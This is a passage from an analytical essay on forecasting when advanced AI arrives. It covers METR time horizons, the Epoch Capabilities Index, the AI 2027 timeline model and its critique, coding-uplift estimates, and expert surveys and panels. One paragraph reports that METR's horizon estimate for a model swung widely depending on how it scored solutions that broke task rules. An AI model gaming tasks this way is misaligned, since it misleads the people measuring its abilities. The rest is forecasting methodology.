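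The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. In Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. If all the human times are too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which is about five months on the faster trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number moves the trend line without changing its slope. One bias that could change the slope remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks are longer than they appear, and horizons have grown faster than the trend suggests.

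Scoring decisions can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored solutions that broke the rules of the tasks. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if these solutions counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

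In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 instead used five tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026).

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer tasks. Faisal, relaying a report by The Information, writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, which matches Cotra's original 80th percentile and is well below her revised guess, although the tasks have changed since both forecasts.

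So METR's measure can again distinguish between leading models on tasks with checkable answers, but less precisely than when horizons were an hour or two. It is much less informative about work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is progress, but it can't be turned into a doubling time.

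### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many tests is another way to keep measuring progress after individual tests become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale, as Epoch AI explains. It borrows a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. The basic equation is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b·(C_m − D_b)))

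C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the available results. Results from models tested on several benchmarks show how difficult those benchmarks are relative to one another.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 170 scores 98% and 88%. The hard benchmark separates the two models much more clearly than the easy one, and the index puts both models on the same scale as older models tested only on the easy one.

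*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses it to forecast capabilities, look for sudden accelerations, and estimate the rate of algorithmic improvement. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic relied partly on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the study's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

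Unlike a time horizon, an ECI score has meaning only on its own scale, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nobody knows what score an Automated Coder would have. An overall score can also hide differences that matter to a forecast. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

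The index and the time horizon both showed faster progress from 2024, but they are not independent evidence of it because both rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Companies have begun to publish data on how well their models perform tasks that employees assign. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

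If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag behind the benchmark trend by five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. In that case, the benchmark trend is too steep for real work, and adding a fixed delay would not correct it. However, June to October is a short period for estimating a slope.

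An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by vague or impossible assignments. Suppose 15% of tasks fail this way and the curve from earlier, with β at 0.6, applies to the rest. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest, which makes its 80% horizon a fifth as long as it would be without those failures. Part of Naam's gap could therefore come from the assignments themselves. But a company that wants to replace its engineers needs AI that can handle vague assignments too, so the gap is still a reason to forecast a later date for an Automated Coder than the benchmark trend gives.

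### How the shape of the curve can decide the date

All the calculations so far use a constant doubling time. The timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also allowed the doubling time to shrink. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The modelers divided most of their probability about equally between exponential growth and "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

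The most detailed criticism came later that year from a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = (T₀/α)·(1 − (1 − α)^n)

As n grows, the last factor approaches 1, so even infinitely many doublings take only T₀/α months. With the model's central values, a first doubling of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal notes that the curve would still reach a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon were a trillion years.

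Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, disagreed greatly about the requirement. Lifland chose an 80% horizon of ten years and Jurkovic one of a month and a half. Starting from the model's 15 minutes, and leaving out its allowance for AI speeding up research, the curve's shape matters more than their disagreement:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
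|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

The two requirements give dates 28 months apart if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months apart on the superexponential curve. On that curve, the date depends heavily on α. With a ten-year requirement, the wait is 51 months if α is 5% and 28 months if it is 15%. The original model fixed α at 10%, so its simulations left out one of the most important reasons to doubt the result. This uncertainty is structural, because exponential and superexponential curves can both fit the past data fairly well and still give very different dates.

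One of the modelers' arguments for the superexponential curve was that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal was skeptical, partly because short tasks have far more tutorials and examples, and language models depend on such data.

The AI Futures Project replied that most of the criticisms were wrong, but paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Correcting one error titotal had found delayed Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections, including some from another critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The modelers agreed that many curves fit the data and that they had not justified the superexponential curve well, but they decided it deserved more weight than they had given it.

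In their reply they repeated an argument they had made for the original model, that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. This is a good argument about the eventual shape of the curve, but it doesn't establish when the change happens. Growth could stay exponential until well after AI can replace software engineers, and the argument gives no reason to set α at 10% rather than 3%. Fithian found that difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes, which is some evidence that long tasks had not yet started to get easier in this sense.

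### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other quantities to extrapolate, of which they prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

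An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of their model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

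| Change | Doublings needed | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

The required uplift affects this forecast the least, which is an advantage over using time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the project's full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months.

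The present uplift is much harder to establish. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average, though they may have overestimated. If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the starting value is wrong but the doubling time is still correct. If that factor were two, the forecast would be one doubling, or five months, too early.

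The forecast's most influential growth rate comes largely from opinion surveys at the same company, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to about 3.5 months because the last survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual ECI trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

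The other new quantity is the revenue of AI companies. Customers pay for results on their own work, including vague assignments, so revenue avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. But it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, and the amount of revenue that would accompany an Automated Coder is a guess. If revenue tripled every year, a fourfold error in that guess would move the forecast date by 15 months.

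Like extrapolating the time-horizon trend, both methods assume that uplift or revenue will keep growing at the recent rate with whatever design comes next. Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three trends come from the same few companies during the same period of rapid growth in reinforcement learning. If that growth slowed, all three forecasts could be too early.

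The three forecasters also combined the methods with their own judgment, assuming that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They disagreed far more about how late it might come. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would come after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would come after October 2070.

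## Asking researchers and forecasters

Another way to estimate a date is to ask people who follow AI closely. Respondents have to weigh privately whether today's methods are enough, whether they need a new training recipe, or whether something has to replace the Transformer. Their answers therefore allow for paradigm change, which an extrapolated trend does not do by itself. But the answers don't show how likely respondents think a paradigm change is, or how far it would move the date.

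As a formula, a respondent's probability that a milestone arrives by year t is

P(t) = w₁·F₁(t) + w₂·F₂(t) + …

w₁ is the probability that the first system to reach the milestone uses design 1, and F₁(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives by year t if it does. Most surveys collect only P(t).

Two people can give the same probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a given year for quite different reasons. Suppose Ana is confident that present designs will lead to HLMI, most likely around 2040. Ben gives present designs a 50% chance of getting there before 2035, and thinks that otherwise HLMI will need a new paradigm and arrive after 2045. Both would say there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, although Ben considers 2040 one of the least likely years for it to arrive. If present designs then stalled, Ben would expect HLMI after 2045, while Ana would need to make a new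 forecast from scratch.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 per response and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 1,714 gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about the full automation of labor, meaning every occupation. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2025.

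Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a single peak, to each person's points and averaged the curves. A single peak cannot represent a belief like Ben's, so fitting the curves discards some information about design before they are averaged.

| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
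|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Yet the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, moved only 1.0 year earlier on average. Perhaps respondents kept much the same view of the next few years but became more confident that present designs could reach HLMI. Or perhaps people are so unsure of their long-range dates that a year of exciting news can shift them by a decade. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because respondents weren't asked how likely they thought present designs were to reach HLMI.

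Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. This might suggest that researchers see compute as somewhat more important than design, but an unusual number answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

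The survey also covered takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. These answers have hardly changed since 2016, even though the expected date of HLMI has changed.

### How wording moves the date

Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years. They gave the other half fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead, in the HLMI question) and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's put it by 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 weights both groups equally, since nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers.

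Changing the form of the survey question moves the date by 17 years, even though it gives respondents no information about AI. Most effects of design are smaller. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, for example, going from the short horizon to the long one delays the date by 13 years.

The forecasts for HLMI and the full automation of labor are 69 years apart. No fact about design could explain this gap, because a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, whatever its architecture. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes in how the questions were asked. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last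 to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because each survey used nearly the same wording. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022. So researchers did come to expect earlier dates, but the date of 2047 could easily have been 2040 or 2057.

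### Expert panels and prediction markets

The 2023 survey is three years old. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveying the same panelists repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panelists spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for the 2023 survey.

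The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labor. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists.

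The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 only if it comes this century, and they put a 20% chance on it not doing so. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s.

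That is about ten years later than the 2047 of the earlier survey, even though the panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet, since it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. The later date doesn't necessarily mean that AI researchers have become more cautious, because only 63 of the 277 experts who answered in late 2025 were computer scientists, while 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. The date also depends on when the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could take years of argument after the system is built.

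Questions about what a panel will decide are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose that description in 2030. A forecaster certain that the share would be 23% would see no chance of a majority choosing "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after titotal and others pointed out the mistake.

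Prediction markets and forecasting sites give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the central estimates of prediction markets fell in the 2030s. On Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, the expected wait for AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. These definitions rely on specific tests, which a system might pass well before it could do every job.

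One advantage of a prediction market is that people can change their positions daily. In a real-money market, the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens roughly equals the event's probability, but only if the contract settles soon. If investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that settles in twenty years on an event with a 50% chance is worth only about 19 cents, so its price greatly understates the probability. Like a survey answer, a market price also combines the probabilities under all possible model designs into one number.

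### Asking about design directly

For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked people how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". More than 60% thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would need a substantial share of symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and concepts.

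The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on robots and embodied AI, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If about a third answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents about 120 people.

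Even if the figure is right for the whole field, it is hard to use in a forecast because "unlikely" and "current approaches" are both vague. Grace and colleagues defined "unlikely" in their own survey as a probability of 10% to 40%, and a 40% chance that present methods suffice would bring a forecast's early dates much closer. By "current approaches", some respondents may have meant to include reasoning models, which were then only months old, while others may have meant only pretraining.

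The question also didn't ask for a date. A researcher could believe that scaling will fail and that a better design will arrive in 2029. The AAAI survey thus provides only a rough weight for one design. Grace and colleagues provide dates but no weights, and the two groups of respondents differ too much to simply combine their answers.

### Conditional questions

*Conditional elicitation* asks people what they would expect if a stated event happened. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this method with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants gave the probability that progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if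 effective compute had grown 10-fold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that training improvements after pretraining were the likeliest part to speed up, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. The organizers then asked for the same probability under several conditions:

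| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more skeptical |

Assuming that AI could do the month-long projects reduced the difference between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would be able to do such projects. Assuming that AI would pass RE-Bench had little effect, because many participants already expected it to by 2027.

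Conditional forecasts can also imply probabilities that forecasters weren't asked for. Suppose a superforecaster gives 8% overall, 18% if AI masters month-long projects, and 2% if it doesn't. Those answers imply a 37.5% chance that AI will master them, since 0.375 × 18% + 0.625 × 2% = 8%. An organizer can also ask for that probability directly and have the participant explain any difference.

The groups remained far apart on the effects of such an acceleration. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Judging by the written explanations, one reason may be that participants understood the question differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that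 AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The pilot had only 18 participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the numbers are only suggestive. The misunderstanding is still a useful warning to anyone who writes forecasting questions with conditions about how models are designed.

### A set of questions that separates the designs

The pilot used abilities as its conditions, but the same method works for designs. A survey could ask the following questions about HLMI, after giving its definition:

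1. What is the probability that HLMI will exist before 2100?
2. Suppose it will. What is the probability that the first system to reach it is (a) a Transformer trained by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning, with more compute, more data and gradual improvements; (b) a Transformer trained mainly by a method that no leading model used in 2026; or (c) a system with a different architecture? The answers must add up to 100%.
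3. Suppose the first system to reach HLMI is of type (a). By what year do you see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it exists? Answer again for (b) and (c).
4. Leaving designs aside, by what year do you see a 50% chance of HLMI, if it comes before 2100?
5. What result in the next two years would most change your answer to question 2?

In questions 3 and 4, the organizers should give a random half of the respondents fixed years instead, to measure the effect of the wording.

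The word "first" matters because the formula at the start of the section requires the date for worlds where present designs reach HLMI before any other design. Someone might think that present designs would take until 2070 if they were the only ones available, but that another design would almost certainly get there sooner. In worlds where present designs still come first, they must have been fairly quick.

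Here is how the answers combine for two imaginary respondents who agree on the dates for each design and differ only in the weights:

| HLMI by | Present design (a) | New training method (b) | New architecture (c) | Weights of 60, 25 and 15% | Weights of 20, 30 and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 15% | 5% | 29% | 15% |
| 2035 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 64% | 41% |
| 2045 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 85% | 68% |
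| 2060 | 100% | 95% | 80% | 96% | 89% |

Interpolating between the rows gives medians of about 2033 and 2038, and the difference comes entirely from the weights. The answers also show in advance how each forecast should change with news. If it became clear that present designs would not get there first, the median of the respondent who gave them 60% should move from 2033 to 2039, and the other's from 2038 to 2041. An ordinary survey would have recorded only the original medians, so researchers would have had to ask everyone again to learn the new ones.

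This approach has drawbacks. Few people have a considered view of when an unknown architecture will succeed, so a precise-looking answer may be a guess. Designs also overlap, so the survey would need a rule for classifying, say, a Transformer with a new kind of memory attached. The questions would probably suit a panel that spends 44 minutes on a survey better than a mass mailing.

### Who answers

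Early surveys showed how much the choice of respondents can matter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, while 72 came from the group keenest to take part, people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences and found that the choice of conference significantly affected every forecast. Those at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and with less uncertainty.

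Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling invitees only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. They also compared samples of people who did and didn't respond. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Neither citations nor time in the field significantly affected the date given for HLMI. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond. If people in Asia make up 40% of the field, for example, their lower response rate would reduce their share of the answers to about 34% and shift the average by less than a year.

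That guards well against bias from traits the researchers could look up. It can't rule out that people with unusual opinions were more willing to answer, although only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would come. The shortage of people from industry may matter more now than it did in 2023, because companies now keep a lot of what they know about their newest designs unpublished.

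Forecasts can also appear to shift because different people are answering, even if no one has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* avoids this problem by following the same individuals from one forecast to the next, and LEAP can do the same. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, expectations for AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 points among the experts and 0.39 among the superforecasters.

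### Slow updating and shared errors

LEAP's questions about METR's time horizon directly test whether forecasters keep up with AI progress. When the spring 2026 wave opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That was the long-run trend, but horizons since 2023 had been doubling in a little over four months, a pace that would have given almost 6 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

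The experts also gave 2030 as the median year for an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and the superforecasters gave 2028. According to Faisal, leading models had a 50% horizon of about a working week by November 2026. On the example success curve from the previous section, the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or about 8 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, but even the superforecasters' date seems to have been too late.

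Some people therefore dismiss older forecasts altogether. *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to the 2022 superforecasters because they answered before ChatGPT appeared, made very inaccurate compute forecasts, and had earned their reputation on short-range political questions. These objections are fair for the 2022 forecasts but weaker for the 2026 panel, in which superforecasters changed their views more than the experts did and now expect AGI slightly sooner. The gap between benchmarks and real work also justifies some caution.

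Surveying more people does not remove a mistake they share, just as pooling many model families does not remove an error common to all of them. Shared mistakes can come from *herding*, in which people move toward what others think, or from reading the same news. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), many panelists who thought AI would soon help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, cited the same remark by the head of Google DeepMind.

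However, the panelists disagreed too much to have simply copied one another. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 30% to 81% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

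### Few long-range forecasts have come due

Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved questions needed to check whether people's probabilities are accurate. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting and that the framing effects are a reason to trust their answers less. But they argue that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, that AI researchers at least know the technology, and that the answers should be used alongside other evidence.

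In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI, earlier than researchers had expected. In 2023, researchers thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030.

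The success favors the higher forecasts, though a single success doesn't prove that 10% was a bad estimate. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less, so the result was at least five times as likely under the first group's forecasts as under the second's. Many of the low forecasts rested on the belief that language models could not do this kind of mathematics and that it would take "entirely new architectures". Others rested on the prize rules, which require at least two years of checking after publication. If the panel had asked for separate probabilities, it could now tell how much of the error came from underestimating present designs.

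## Allowing for a change of paradigm

Compute forecasts and fitted trends describe designs that already exist. To allow for a design that nobody has invented yet, a forecaster has to judge how likely such a design is to matter, and whether it is necessary for reaching the milestone or might only bring it sooner. People who have followed AI for decades disagree about both questions.

### Whether present designs are enough

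The shortest timelines come from people who expect today's language models, with more compute and steady improvement, to automate AI research. Dates this early leave little time for a new paradigm to replace these models. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues had brought their dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027, because METR had estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic.

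Some people at the leading companies also treat the remaining gaps as ordinary research problems. One gap is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that there would be a satisfying solution in 2026.

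In December 2025, Dwarkesh (2025) pointed out that companies were training models in separate skills, such as building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn such skills by themselves, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that within a year Dwarkesh had come to expect superintelligence by 2030.

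Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In a talk in Seoul in October, he said that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict (IT之家, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun wants *world models*, which learn physical cause and effect and predict the results of their own actions.

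In November, Yann LeCun repeated his claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). Even if this is true, it would not rule out current designs, because developers already train leading models on images and with reinforcement learning too.

LeCun's alternative would still use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the first AGI will combine deep learning with something else. He has long favored symbolic methods for the other part.

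### Yudkowsky's objection to Biological Anchors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) doubts that anyone can calculate when AGI will arrive. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first of these follows a smooth curve.

His cautionary example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, and that AI would match the human brain at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2008. But Moravec had estimated only the computation needed to run a brain, and could not have known that AI would depend on training runs that use vastly more.

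Biological Anchors assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought a steady rate could not represent a change of method. He argued that the same rate, applied to the past, implied that a design from before the Transformer could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice the compute. It also implied that the techniques of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support him on language models, since the LSTM needed much more than twice the Transformer's compute even at sizes far below GPT-2's.

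He also thought the forecast was predictably too late. Researchers keep looking for more efficient methods and rarely forget the ones they have, so the resources needed to build AGI tend to fall. If present methods would take until 2050, somebody would probably find a better one first. He said he knew far less about when AGI would arrive. He seldom gives dates, although he once took a not entirely serious bet on 2030 at even odds, which Alexander mentions in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*.

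In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that no such paradigm change has happened yet, but that Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI before 2050. Yudkowsky's argument required only that deep learning succeed early or that something else replace it. So far, the first looks more likely.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever data or training their developers add. He thinks a fairly simple learning algorithm that no one has discovered yet will reach it instead.

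His evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layout, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome. A brain that evolved on the African savannah nonetheless went on to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes's estimates for an AI that learns in a similar way are extreme:

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Arrival of superintelligence | Probably 5 to 25 years from June 2025 |
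| Compute to train a human-level system | Less than a thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Research needed between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time for that step | 0 to 2 years |

He says the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions of person-years of research for the same step. In July 2026 he added that language models' long series of efficiency gains, to the extent it is real, comes from features such as their reliance on huge amounts of data and compute. He doesn't expect brain-like AI to need a similar series.

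The brain is proof that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists. It is much weaker evidence that researchers could go from a first working version to superintelligence in 30 person-years. It also doesn't show that language models can't reach the same milestones by a different route, and Byrnes says he isn't arguing in the essay that they can't.

### Why the logic matters as much as the numbers

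If a forecaster gives the current paradigm a 70% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030 and a new paradigm a 10% chance, the combined probability depends on how the two outcomes are related.

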